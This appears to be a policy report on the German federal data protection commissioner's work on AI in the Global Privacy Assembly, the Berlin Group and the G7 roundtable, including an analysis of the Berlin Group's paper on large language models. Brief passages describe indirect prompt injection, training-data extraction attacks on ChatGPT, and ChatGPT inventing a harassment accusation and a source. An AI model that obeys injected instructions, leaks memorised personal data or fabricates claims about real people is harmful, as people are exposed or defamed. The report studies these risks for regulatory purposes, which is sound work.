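# The German Federal Data Protection Commissioner's international work on AI: the G7 roundtable, the Berlin Group and the Global Privacy Assembly

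## The German commissioner and three international forums, 1979 to 2021

The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI, from its German title) is Germany's independent national data protection authority, which supervises how organisations handle personal data. The abbreviation refers to both the office and its holder. The BfDI works with foreign counterparts on artificial intelligence (AI) in three forums. The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) is the worldwide association of data protection authorities, the Berlin Group is an international working group on technology, and the G7 roundtable is a yearly meeting of the authorities of the G7 countries and the EU. None of them can make binding law, but they have produced a series of texts on AI, from a declaration of principles in 2018 to a resolution on AI agents in November 2026.

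### The BfDI's powers at home

The office dates from 1978. The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, elects the commissioner on the government's proposal for a five-year term, renewable once (BfDI, *Tasks and powers*). Ulrich Kelber held the post until 2024, and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider followed. She stepped back in March 2026, less than two years into her term (Hausding 2026, *Bundestag wählt neuen Datenschutzbeauftragten*). Moritz Hennemann has held the office since the autumn of 2026.

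The BfDI mainly applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds organisations across the EU. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) supplements it. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, which includes a name on a web page that a developer copies into a training set. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or legitimate interest. The BfDI must name its own legal bases when it handles a citizen's complaint. One of them is consent, which the citizen may revoke at any time, though earlier processing stays lawful.

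Two further GDPR principles recur in the international texts on AI. Purpose limitation forbids an organisation from reusing data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Data minimisation allows it to process only as much data as that purpose requires. Both are hard to apply to machine learning, because developers gather very large amounts of data and often do not know in advance everything a model will do.

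The BfDI has strong powers over the bodies it supervises. Its staff can demand answers, documents and entry to premises without concrete suspicion. It can order an organisation to change its processing, stop it or erase data. Its power to impose fines is narrower, covering telecommunications and postal companies and federal enterprises that compete in the market, such as the KfW bank, but not ministries.

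The main limit on the commissioner's authority is which bodies it covers. These are mostly federal authorities, from ministries and security agencies to job centres and many statutory health insurers, according to the BfDI's *Competence of the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information*. The commissioner also supervises companies under the Security Clearance Check Act, as well as telecommunications and postal companies. Supervision of telecommunications and postal companies covers only the data they process to provide those services, so it excludes a telephone company's staff records, for example. Nearly all other businesses answer to the authority of their own federal state under Section 40 of the BDSG, according to activeMind.legal's *Supervisory authorities under German data protection law*.

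The BfDI can therefore intervene when a federal agency uses a chatbot, but it cannot order a start-up in Munich to delete training data. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln* that nearly every AI project in Germany handles personal data and so has to deal with one of 16 state authorities, which do not always interpret the GDPR in the same way. The BfDI nevertheless represents all the German authorities on the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities coordinate how they interpret the GDPR.

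This division may not last. *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the federal cabinet adopted key points for a reform that would move the supervision of business almost entirely to the BfDI. The government has announced the necessary change to the BDSG for 2027, apparently without planning to seek the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states. The state authorities call the plan legally untenable and costly. They have said in the past that the BfDI would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900, whereas Specht-Riemenschneider, while in office, estimated that it would need between the high tens and the low hundreds of additional posts. The cabinet's paper gives no figure and makes the plan subject to funding. If parliament passes the reform, most AI developers in Germany will answer to the BfDI, and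 its international positions will matter more to them than they do now.

### How the three forums began and how they decide

The Global Privacy Assembly, the oldest of the three forums, began in Bonn in 1979. The Federal Commissioner invited foreign counterparts to the first international data protection conference, which has since met every year in different places, according to the BfDI's *Global Privacy Assembly*. The conference took its present name in Tirana in 2019 and now has over 130 member authorities. The BfDI is a founding member and sits in several of its working groups.

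Under the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Rules and Procedures* (2024), only public bodies can join, and they must supervise data protection law as one of their main tasks, with adequate powers and independence. A member proposing a resolution needs at least four co-sponsors, if possible from different legal and cultural backgrounds, and normally has to submit the draft eight weeks before the Closed Session, the part of the annual meeting reserved for members and observers. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, a majority of the votes cast decides, not counting abstentions, and any member can have its dissent noted in the adopted text. Each country has one vote, cast by the national authority or the country's most representative member, which in Germany's case appears to be the BfDI. The voting member should first consult any other members from its country.

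The Berlin Group is a looser forum. The Berlin commissioner, a state authority separate from the BfDI, set it up in 1983 within the framework of the international conference. Its official name is the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology, but until some years ago the name ended in "Telecommunications". The group's *Report from International Working Group on Data Protection in Telecommunications* (2017) describes its discussions as taking place in a "rather informal atmosphere". Its members include government agencies, international organisations, non-governmental organisations and academics as well as data protection authorities. Kelber took over the chair from the Berlin commissioner in March 2021, according to the BfDI's *Berlin Group*, and the BfDI has held it since.

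The group's working papers pass through three stages. A drafting team prepares the text, the members discuss it at a meeting, and a written procedure then formalises the adoption. The written vote gives members who missed the meeting a say. The BfDI's *Joint statement on Berlin Group* records that members at a meeting in Ottawa supported a paper on central bank digital currencies and left its formal adoption for later. The paper came from a team under the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions. According to the BfDI, the group's paper on large language models also went through a written procedure after a meeting in Oslo in June 2024.

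The much newer G7 roundtable grew out of Data Free Flow with Trust, the G7 policy of letting data cross borders where they stay protected. The G7's digital ministers had announced a plan of cooperation on this policy in April 2021. The authorities first met on 7 and 8 September 2021, by videoconference, with the British Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, as chair. *First G7 of Data Protection Authorities* (2021), by the French authority, CNIL, lists seven national participants and no EU body. The Federal Trade Commission, whose main business is consumer protection and competition, represented the United States. The participants' closing joint communiqué, *Data Free Flow with Trust* (2021), describes the new forum as a "flexible environment" for discussion. It sets out no voting rules, and a communiqué records what all the participants have agreed.

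### What legal force the texts have

The texts these three forums issue have no legal force of their own. A G7 communiqué is a political undertaking by the issuing authorities, mostly to talk, exchange information and argue for a position. A Global Privacy Assembly resolution is the joint position of an association that, under its own rules, has no legal status. A Berlin Group working paper is expert advice. A company breaks no law by ignoring any of these texts, and no authority can fine it for doing so. If a text repeats a duty in the GDPR, that duty is binding, but only because of the GDPR and only where the GDPR applies.

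Even GPA members do not have to act on its resolutions. The rules only encourage them to tell the secretariat what they have done at home in response. In Jerusalem in 2010, the conference itself called for governments to meet and develop a binding international instrument on privacy, in a resolution that appears in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions*.

Data protection authorities complain of too few staff, so one could object to their spending staff time on texts that bind nobody. The BfDI replies that the GPA's documents address companies, authorities and other organisations around the world, attract wide attention and influence national legislators. This has some merit, because the officials who vote on a resolution also enforce binding laws at home, and the BfDI has the statutory task of advising the Bundestag and the federal government on legislation. A company that operates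 in many countries can also learn from a joint text what its supervisors are likely to ask of it. But the BfDI names no law that a resolution has changed, and the GPA will have trouble showing one as long as members report their follow-up only if they wish. The members tried to improve follow-up a little with the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024), which gave a subcommittee the job of working with the sponsors of each resolution on its timely implementation.

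### The first principles for AI, 2018 to 2021

The GPA's work on AI starts from the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the members adopted in Brussels on 23 October 2018, a year before the conference changed its name. CNIL, the EDPS and the Italian authority, the Garante, wrote it. The BfDI was one of fourteen co-sponsors, so it lent the text its support but was not among the authors. The declaration contains six principles:

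1. Fairness: organisations should use AI in line with its original purpose and with people's reasonable expectations, and should consider its effects on groups and on society as well as on the individual.
2. Accountability: everyone in the chain, from developer to user, shares responsibility for an AI system's effects and should monitor them through audits and impact assessments.
3. Transparency: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and what it is for, and outsiders should be able to audit it.
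4. Ethics by design: developers should build privacy into a system from the start and should document its expected impact at the outset and throughout its life.
5. Empowerment: people should be able to exercise their rights, such as access, objection and erasure, and to resist or challenge decisions that a machine makes about them.
6. Non-discrimination: organisations should reduce unlawful bias that arises from the data, among other things by keeping those data accurate and as complete as possible.

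Much of this resembles the GDPR, which had begun to apply five months earlier. One difference is in the fifth principle. The GDPR gives people a qualified right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The commissioners were writing for the whole world, and many countries have no such right, so they asked for it "where applicable" and, elsewhere, for a much weaker right to challenge the decision afterwards. The first principle goes beyond the GDPR's usual focus on the individual by also covering effects on groups and society.

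The declaration also created a permanent working group on ethics and data protection in AI to promote the principles among governments, companies, researchers and standards bodies. A permanent group was unusual, since the Global Privacy Assembly's working groups typically run for one year.

The working group's first large product was the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The BfDI had a greater part in this resolution, as one of four main sponsors with the authorities of Hong Kong, Colombia and the United Kingdom. Under the GPA's rules, the main sponsors put the proposal forward. The resolution does not show which sponsor wrote what. The head of the Hong Kong authority co-chaired the working group at the time (PCPD, 2020).

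The resolution turns the accountability principle into twelve measures. Before an organisation puts an AI system to use, it should assess the impact on human rights, test the system for accuracy, security and bias, and keep records of both. It should publish the results of the assessment and disclose that it uses AI, what data the system uses and what logic it follows. An identifiable person should be answerable for each decision, and the people affected should get an explanation and human intervention if they ask. Once the system is running, people should keep monitoring it, staff should have a channel for reporting problems, and the organisation should be ready for an audit by the data protection authority. The last measure is to discuss wider social and economic effects with outside groups. The members only urged organisations "to consider implementing" the measures, and encouraged governments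 to consider changing the law where it did not yet make such duties clear.

The measures drew on a survey of the GPA's members in May and June 2020. Of the 38 authorities that replied, 68% had no law or guideline specifically on accountability in the use of AI, and the same share thought legislation was the most important thing governments could contribute. Most respondents rated 13 of the 14 measures in the questionnaire as important. The exception was personal liability for company directors, which only about half supported. One of the popular measures, holding organisations liable when an AI system fails, was left out of the resolution's final twelve. The resolution kept certification only as something for governments and others to work on with the authorities. A weakness of the survey is that fewer than a third of the GPA's more than 130 members answered, and those with an interest in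 AI were probably the most likely to do so.

In September 2021 the G7 data protection and privacy authorities discussed AI as one of seven topics at their first roundtable. They claimed a leading role in the governance of AI, on the ground that AI is built on data, and asked for the staff and money to fill that role. They wanted AI to be transparent and explainable and to respect purpose limitation and data minimisation. They also called for "red lines" against systems incompatible with fundamental rights, but did not specify which ones. The passage on AI uses a phrase from German constitutional law, the "right to informational self-determination", but so does the 2018 declaration, which the BfDI did not write, so the phrase is poor evidence of German involvement in the drafting. The BfDI took on the job of hosting the authorities in Bonn in 2022, when Germany would hold the G7 presidency.

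## From the Bonn roundtable to the first joint texts on generative AI, 2022 and 2023

### The Bonn roundtable, September 2022

The G7 data protection authorities met in Bonn on 7 and 8 September 2022, during Germany's G7 presidency, and Ulrich Kelber chaired the meeting. It was their first meeting in person, according to the BfDI's *G7 Privacy Advocates and Privacy Authorities want to advance DFFT* (2022). Besides the national authorities, the roundtable now includes the EDPS and the chair of the European Data Protection Board, according to the BfDI's *G7-Roundtable*.

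The Bonn roundtable dealt mainly with data flows, not AI. The idea of "Data Free Flow with Trust" comes from a 2019 speech by Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister. Countries protect personal data differently, so a company that sends data abroad often needs a legal tool to keep them protected. It can use standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to meet certain standards, or obtain a certificate. It needs neither if an adequacy decision has recognised the other country's protection as sufficient. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2022), the participants undertook to look for common elements in these tools, so that the tools might one day work together across legal systems. They also urged the US government and the European Commission to speed up work on a new transatlantic framework, and asked for clear legal limits on governments' access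 to privately held data.

The second subject was international data spaces, in which organisations share data voluntarily, within one sector or across several. The authorities called them an "emerging approach" and discussed their prospects, but set no conditions for them.

The communiqué contains little about AI. Its main text has sixteen paragraphs and mentions AI only in two lists of topics. The Italian Garante wrote the four paragraphs of the 28-paragraph annex that are about AI as such. AI was one of five new topics, alongside transfer tools, privacy-enhancing technologies, the removal of identifying details from data, and commercial surveillance. A working group under the British authority had also exchanged updates on AI, online tracking and pandemic technology. In its piece on commercial surveillance, the US Federal Trade Commission argued that strict limits on data use could reduce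 harm from algorithms.

The Garante wanted the G7 authorities to propose a "distinctive ethical and cultural model for AI governance" and rejected the use of AI for mass surveillance and manipulation. It did not describe the model or propose any duties for developers. The BfDI's named contribution to the annex was the passage on transfer tools, which it prepared with the French and Japanese authorities. Kelber's summary in the press release does not mention AI. The Bonn meeting matters to the later work on AI mainly because the authorities decided there to make the roundtable permanent, with the commissioners meeting every year and their experts staying in contact between meetings.

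### Facial recognition, October 2022

The Global Privacy Assembly was more specific about AI that autumn, though on one technology only. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a mathematical template and compares it with others, either to confirm who someone is or to find an unknown person in a database. At their meeting in Istanbul the members adopted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for the Appropriate Use of Personal Information* (2022), which has six principles:

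1. Lawful basis: an organisation should have a lawful basis both for capturing a face and for the database with which it compares that face.
2. Reasonableness, necessity and proportionality: it should show that the technology works for its purpose and that no less intrusive method would do. Convenience is not enough.
3. Protection of human rights: it should assess the effects on privacy, free expression and discrimination.
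4. Transparency: it should inform people in plain language, for which a sign on the wall will generally not suffice.
5. Accountability: a trained person should check a match wherever reasonable, and the police should treat a match as a lead, not as conclusive evidence.
6. Data protection principles: the usual rules apply too, so an organisation should, for example, generally delete at once any captured template that matches nobody in the database.

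More than 120 authorities adopted the resolution, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The BfDI was not one of its seven sponsors or sixteen co-sponsors.

Two of the detailed points concern scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. The members warned that many jurisdictions do not consider it lawful or fair to scrape images from public platforms for a facial recognition database. They added that organisations should not assume they may use public images to train a facial recognition system without people's knowledge and consent "or another lawful basis". Scraping text soon raised the same problem on a much larger scale.

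### ChatGPT and the Italian order

On 30 November 2022 the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate text. LLMs are a form of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Much of the authorities' earlier work on AI had dealt with organisations that use it to identify people or make decisions about them. Generative AI could affect anyone named on a public web page, even if they never used it, and could generate false statements about them.

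The Garante acted first, ordering OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to temporarily stop processing the data of users in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not tell users it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for collecting data en masse to train its algorithms, and did not check users' ages (Paganini, *Italy's Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*, 2023). OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

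After a video meeting with OpenAI, the Garante set out its terms in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the order if OpenAI carried out seven measures by 30 April, with two more to follow. OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it trained its models, let people ask for the correction or erasure of false data about them, and introduce an age gate. It also had to submit a plan for real age verification by the end of May.

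Under the decision, OpenAI could no longer rely on its contract with ChatGPT's users as the legal basis for processing their data, and had to choose between consent and legitimate interest. The Garante reserved the right to examine that choice later, according to its press release *ChatGPT*. For data about people that OpenAI had obtained from third parties, the Garante required a notice and a way to object, but named no legal basis. Under the GDPR, the general right to object applies where an organisation relies on legitimate interest or a public task, so the Garante seems to have assumed legitimate interest without approving it.

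ChatGPT was available in Italy again by the end of April, DW reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium* (2023) records how the Garante's vice-president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, described OpenAI's changes at a symposium in Tokyo in June. OpenAI had published a notice about training for users worldwide and made it easier for them to refuse to have their chats used for training. It offered to delete false information because, it said, it was technically unable to correct it. One authority with binding powers had thus changed a worldwide product within a month, which no resolution or communiqué on AI had visibly done. But most of the changes involved informing users and giving them choices, and OpenAI could still train on scraped text. The inquiry continued, partly within a European Data Protection Board task force, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated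 in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

The BfDI had no supervisory authority over OpenAI, so its role in Germany was to advise. In the BfDI's *Stellungnahme des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2023), written for a Bundestag hearing in May, Kelber asked for a duty to disclose the sources of training data and how developers had selected them. He also wanted clear responsibilities for the developers of the underlying models, with penalties. People often deal with a company other than the developer, and Kelber feared that they would have to pursue every operator of the same model to exercise their rights.

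Kelber also thought that minors' data should in principle be kept out of generative AI, for example through filtering. But he opposed protecting minors by requiring users to identify themselves, because that would end anonymous use. The Garante was waiting at the time for OpenAI's age verification plan. The two positions are compatible only if a service can check users' ages without identifying them.

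### The Tokyo statement, June 2023

By the time the G7 authorities met in Tokyo on 20 and 21 June 2023, the Canadian authorities were also investigating ChatGPT, and the host, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, had sent OpenAI a warning. The participants adopted the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023). In *G7 DPAs define priorities for the coming year*, Schlegel noted on behalf of the BfDI that the statement was the roundtable's first separate paper on AI.

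The authorities started from the position that current law already applies to generative AI, even while countries work on special AI laws. The BfDI picked out this point in its own short report, the BfDI's *G7 Roundtable in Tokyo* (2023). The statement then lists eight areas of concern:

1. Legal authority: developers and providers need it for the personal data in their training and test sets, in users' exchanges with the system and in its output, particularly where the data concern children.
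2. Security: attackers may extract personal data from a model or get round its privacy safeguards.
3. Accuracy and fairness: personal data that a system generates should be correct, complete and up to date, and should not lead to discrimination.
4. Transparency: the system's operation should be open and explainable, above all where it helps to make decisions about people.
5. Documentation: technical records should cover the whole development process, so that it is possible to assess compliance.
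6. Individual rights: people should be able to see, correct and erase their data, and to refuse significant decisions that a machine makes alone.
7. Accountability: responsibility should be clear along the supply chain, especially where one company builds its model on another's.
8. Data minimisation: the specified task should set the limit.

Most of the demands that follow are familiar from the GDPR. Developers and providers must comply with existing law. They should practise privacy by design, record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, and enable deployers, the organisations that use a system, to meet their own obligations. This last demand matters in practice because an employer that buys a chatbot can hardly answer a question about its training data without the developer's help. The demand resembles what Kelber had told the Bundestag a month earlier, but the statement does not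 show who drafted which part.

The term "legal authority" is looser than the GDPR's "legal basis", probably because US federal law has no general equivalent of the GDPR's Article 6.

The authorities promised little follow-up. They agreed to continue the discussion in two working groups, on emerging technologies and on enforcement, and to contribute to other international forums. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2023), adopted at the same meeting, lists the technology group's plans for a case study on synthetic data and a paper on terminology. On generative AI, the group announced only that its members would work together and explore how best to protect privacy.

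### The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution, October 2023

The GPA's members addressed the subject four months later in Bermuda, in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) of 20 October. The resolution came from the GPA's permanent working group on AI, which CNIL and the EDPS now chaired. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the group was worried that companies were releasing generative systems to the public, often without assessing them first.

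The EDPS was the only main sponsor of the 2023 resolution on generative AI. The nineteen co-sponsors included the BfDI and the authority of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The BfDI's role is more clearly documented for the other AI resolution of that year, on AI in employment. In 2022 the BfDI, the Garante and the British authority, which led the work, surveyed the GPA's members on the risks of using AI to hire and monitor staff, and the resolution grew out of that survey. The CNIL's *45th Global Privacy Assembly* (2023) reports seven resolutions from Bermuda, two of them on AI.

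Six of the seven national authorities in the G7 roundtable co-sponsored the adopted text on generative AI. The Federal Trade Commission did not, but that does not mean it opposed the text, which records no abstention or dissent. The Commission's recorded abstention concerns three later resolutions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025).

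The resolution has nine principles: lawful basis, purpose limitation, data minimisation, accuracy, transparency, security, privacy by design and default, individual rights, and accountability. The members welcomed the Tokyo statement and addressed mostly the same issues, but they went into more detail and often wrote "must" where the G7 authorities had only named a concern. They addressed developers, deployers and providers (those who put a system on the market or into operation). Only a few duties apply to just one of these groups.

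| Who | Main duties in the resolution |
|---|---|
| Developers | Establish before launch that the system is legal and safe; make no unsupported or premature claims about its accuracy |
| Providers | Inform deployers about privacy risks, and about how they address them, before and during use |
| Deployers | Be open about how, when and why training involved personal data |
| All three | Identify a legal basis where the law requires one; limit and check the data; assess the impact on privacy; secure the system; respect people's rights; document the system and allow external audits |

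This division is not entirely convincing, because a hospital or school that deploys a chatbot has to be open about how the developer collected its training data but usually does not know. The resolution partly makes up for this by asking all three to document their datasets, including sources, licences and filtering. But when they all share a duty, each can blame the others for not meeting it, and the members left it to national law to decide who is responsible for what.

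The resolution goes beyond the Tokyo statement in several other ways. It allows personal data in a training set only if the system's purpose requires them, and only after an impact assessment. Any major change to a system's functions requires a new assessment. The resolution also covers false output, or "hallucinations", and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads. The members asked companies to reduce energy consumption, which is unusual in a text on data protection. They undertook to enforce the law on generative AI and called for coordination among themselves. They also planned to consider an interim report in 2024 and further texts in 2025, when they adopted a resolution on training data.

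### Scraping and the missing legal basis

Neither text settles whether developers may train their models on personal data scraped from public web pages. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities asked for legal authority for training data but did not mention public sources. The members of the Global Privacy Assembly objected to the "indiscriminate collection" of such data without legal authority, and required a legal basis "even when personal data is publicly accessible". But they did not say which basis would be enough, and they required companies to identify one at the outset only where the relevant law demands it.

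Under the GDPR, consent is hardly practical for a developer that copies pages about millions of people it cannot contact. Legitimate interest is a more realistic legal basis. The developer must then have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. A developer can argue that a capable language model needs large amounts of varied text and that filters limit the harm. But someone who wrote in an online forum ten years ago could hardly have expected this use, and cannot object to it without knowing about it. The resolution rules out further processing beyond people's "reasonable expectations", but it does not apply that test to scraping. The previous year's resolution on facial recognition was more definite, perhaps because a database of faces serves to identify people and a language model usually does not.

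Both texts also call for the correction and erasure of personal data, but neither explains how a developer could remove one person's data from a trained model. OpenAI's answer to the Garante suggests that this was a real technical obstacle.

The Italian case left the legal basis for training on users' data unresolved. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million, having found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes, and annulled it on 18 March 2026 solely on jurisdictional grounds. In cross-border cases the GDPR gives the lead to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment,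 and the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment nine months before the Garante's decision. The court did not examine the legal basis for training, which will presumably now be a matter for the Irish authority, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

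## The Berlin Group's work on large language models, 2023 to 2026

### From Rome to publication

The Berlin Group examined the technical side of generative AI, which the G7 authorities and the Global Privacy Assembly had largely left out. It met in Rome on 6 and 7 June 2023, two weeks before the Tokyo roundtable, and chose generative AI and neurotechnology as new subjects. The Garante hosted the meeting and told the members about its temporary ban on ChatGPT, according to the BfDI. Kelber, the chair, wanted the group to adopt at least one paper and take up at least one new subject at every meeting.

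The Berlin Group (officially the IWGDPT) discussed a draft paper on LLMs in December 2023 and adopted it in Oslo in June 2024, together with a paper on data sharing, according to the BfDI's *Berlin Group with new projects and working papers* (2024). Before publication, the chair passed from Kelber to Specht-Riemenschneider, who was in office by September 2024, according to Recording Law's *Germany Data Privacy Laws* (2026). The IWGDPT's *Working Paper on Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) came out on 6 December. In the BfDI's *Berlin Group adopts working papers on LLMs and data sharing* (2024), Specht-Riemenschneider called for personal data to be used lawfully and transparently in training, and for effective supervision that supports innovation.

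The BfDI also ran the group's secretariat, but the paper's title page lists no drafters, so it is unclear how much of the text the BfDI wrote. The paper is more than 70 pages long and is meant for engineers, lawyers and decision-makers. The group says the paper is not legal advice and does not necessarily reflect the position of any member.

### How personal data get into a model

An LLM's training begins with "pre-training" on very large amounts of text, mostly from scraped websites and digitised books. The training program takes a passage, withholds the last word and has the model predict it. It then measures the prediction error and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce it. The program repeats this with many batches of text. Because the withheld word is the correct answer, nobody has to label the text. Nobody has to read it either,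 so a phone number can end up in the training data unnoticed.

The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller set of example conversations. Human evaluators then rank different answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The developers use the second model's scores to reward the LLM for the answers people prefer. The Berlin Group points out that this method also passes on the evaluators' biases.

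When someone uses the finished model, it splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one token after another until the answer is complete. It does not look anything up in its training text. A setting called temperature determines how often it picks a less likely token.

The IWGDPT paper describes risks at each of these stages, starting with scraping. Developers believe that more text makes a better model, and the group says the resulting "data arms race" conflicts with data minimisation. Scraped text can include material from data breaches, posts that a confusing privacy setting made public, and profiles that people put online only to find a job. One public dataset, LAION-5B, contained photographs from private medical records. Scraping also combines scattered details about a person, which can reveal more than any single page. The group fears that people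 will post less once they understand this.

Memorisation occurs when a model retains passages from its training data that someone can later extract. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues, whose work the group cites, extracted training data from ChatGPT. A developer therefore cannot assume that keeping a dataset secret protects the personal data in it.

A model can also produce false statements about people. The group attributes this to training, which rewards predicting a likely next word even if the resulting statement is false. In one well-known case, ChatGPT generated a false accusation of sexual harassment against a real law professor and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. False claims in the training text can also lead to false statements, and correcting the text afterwards does not necessarily change the model's answers.

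The group deals more briefly with data that users enter themselves, mainly through invented cases. In one, a father tells a shop's chatbot about his children's allergies and only later wonders what will happen to the information. The group wants clear consent mechanisms that also cover prompts. It also discusses local models, which run on the user's own device and send nothing to the provider. These need several gigabytes of storage and often twice as much working memory, so the group worries that people with less money would have less privacy. Local models also do not protect the people whose data were in the training text.

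### The safeguards and their limits

The first safeguard is to choose sources carefully. The group distinguishes public data, which their authors meant for wide reuse, from data that are merely accessible to the public. A Wikipedia article is public data in this sense, while a product review or social media post may be merely accessible. This distinction goes further than the G7 statement and the 2023 resolution because it gives developers a way to decide which pages to leave out. But selecting sources takes a lot of time, and even Wikipedia contains personal data.

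Developers can also use software to find and remove personal details from the text before training. This works well for many details, but the software often lacks the context to determine, for example, whether a 16-digit number is a credit card number or something harmless, or whether an address is a politician's office or home. The group therefore recommends such software only alongside other measures.

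Removing duplicates helps because a model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in its training data. However, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022, with a different type of model, that removing duplicates can make previously safe entries easier to extract. The group still considers it good practice.

Differential privacy is the only method on the list with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record, A is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

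P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S]

for every such pair and every S. A small ε means strong protection. With ε = 0.1, adding one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%, so an outsider can hardly tell whether the record was there. In practice, developers usually achieve this by adding random noise to the adjustments of the parameters during training.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If the same phone number is in 50 records, their combined limit is e^(50 × 0.1), or a factor of about 148, which gives almost no protection. Treating everything from one person as one record would be better, but the group notes that this may be impossible with web text, because nobody can tell who wrote what. The method also takes expertise and can make training slower, costlier and less effective. Some researchers therefore apply it only when they fine-tune a model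 on private data. This leaves the scraped text from pre-training unprotected, and the group rejects the assumption that such text carries no privacy risk.

### Erasing a phone number

Suppose a woman once put her mobile number in an online advertisement, a developer scraped the page, and a chatbot now gives the number to anyone who asks. She asks the developer to erase it.

The developer first has to find out where the number comes from. Many chatbots search the web or a database before they answer. If the chatbot found the number that way, deleting the page will help once the search index is updated. If the model memorised the number, deleting the page or the copy used for training will not help. Training adjusted the model's parameters so that these digits became a likely continuation of her name, and the parameters stay that way until someone changes them. They contain no separate entry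 for her that the developer could delete, as it could in a customer database.

The IWGDPT paper covers four possible remedies:

| Remedy | What the developer does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Checks each answer and blocks the number before the user sees it | The model stays the same, and anyone who has a copy can run it without the filter |
| Retraining from scratch | Deletes the number from the training text and trains a new model | Slow and expensive, and any copy of the number that the developer misses goes back in |
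| Exact unlearning | Splits the training text among several sub-models from the start, then retrains only the one that received the number | Works only if the developer built the model this way |
| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the existing parameters to weaken the number's influence | Can be cheaper, but is less precise, and the number may still be extractable |

The woman will probably get a filter. It solves her immediate problem if it works reliably, but it is not erasure in the ordinary sense. Even retraining a model to remove some data may expose other people's data that were previously safe. The group concluded that research on unlearning was at too early a stage to show how effective the technique would be. It also found little public evidence on how well developers' online forms for such requests work.

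### Whether a model contains personal data

The woman's legal position depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. If it does, her right to erasure may extend to the parameters, and every company that stores a copy of the model is processing personal data. If it does not, she can only make demands about the training text and the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

The data protection authority of the state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) took the second view in its July 2024 paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in many other words, and stores only how such fragments relate to one another. The authority argued that the tokens and their relations do not point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, unlike the data the European Court of Justice had found to be personal,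 such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

The HmbBfDI also argued that the research on extraction does not show that models contain personal data. Under the court's case law, information is not personal data if identifying the person would take disproportionate effort or unlawful means. Extraction attacks require expertise, and proving that an output is memorised rather than invented requires access to the training data. Such attacks may also be illegal in Germany. The authority therefore concluded that a company may use a model even if the developer trained it unlawfully. The training must still comply with the GDPR, and people can still demand the correction or erasure of data in a chatbot's input and output.

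The argument from tokens seems too broad, because it would also apply to an address book on a computer. The computer stores the address book as numbers that mean nothing on their own, and the same letters recur in every entry. The address book still relates to people because it reliably returns the right phone number for a name. If a model does the same, how it stores the number should not matter. The Hamburg authority's argument is stronger where a model has learned only general patterns of language, which is probably true of most of its training text.

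The argument from effort depends on how hard extraction is, and that can change. Nasr and colleagues estimated that their attack cost about $200. The HmbBfDI replied that this covered only the queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. But researchers need that comparison to prove memorisation in general, whereas someone who wants to check a single phone number can call it. The legal scholars Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in 2018 that such attacks could make some models legally count as personal data.

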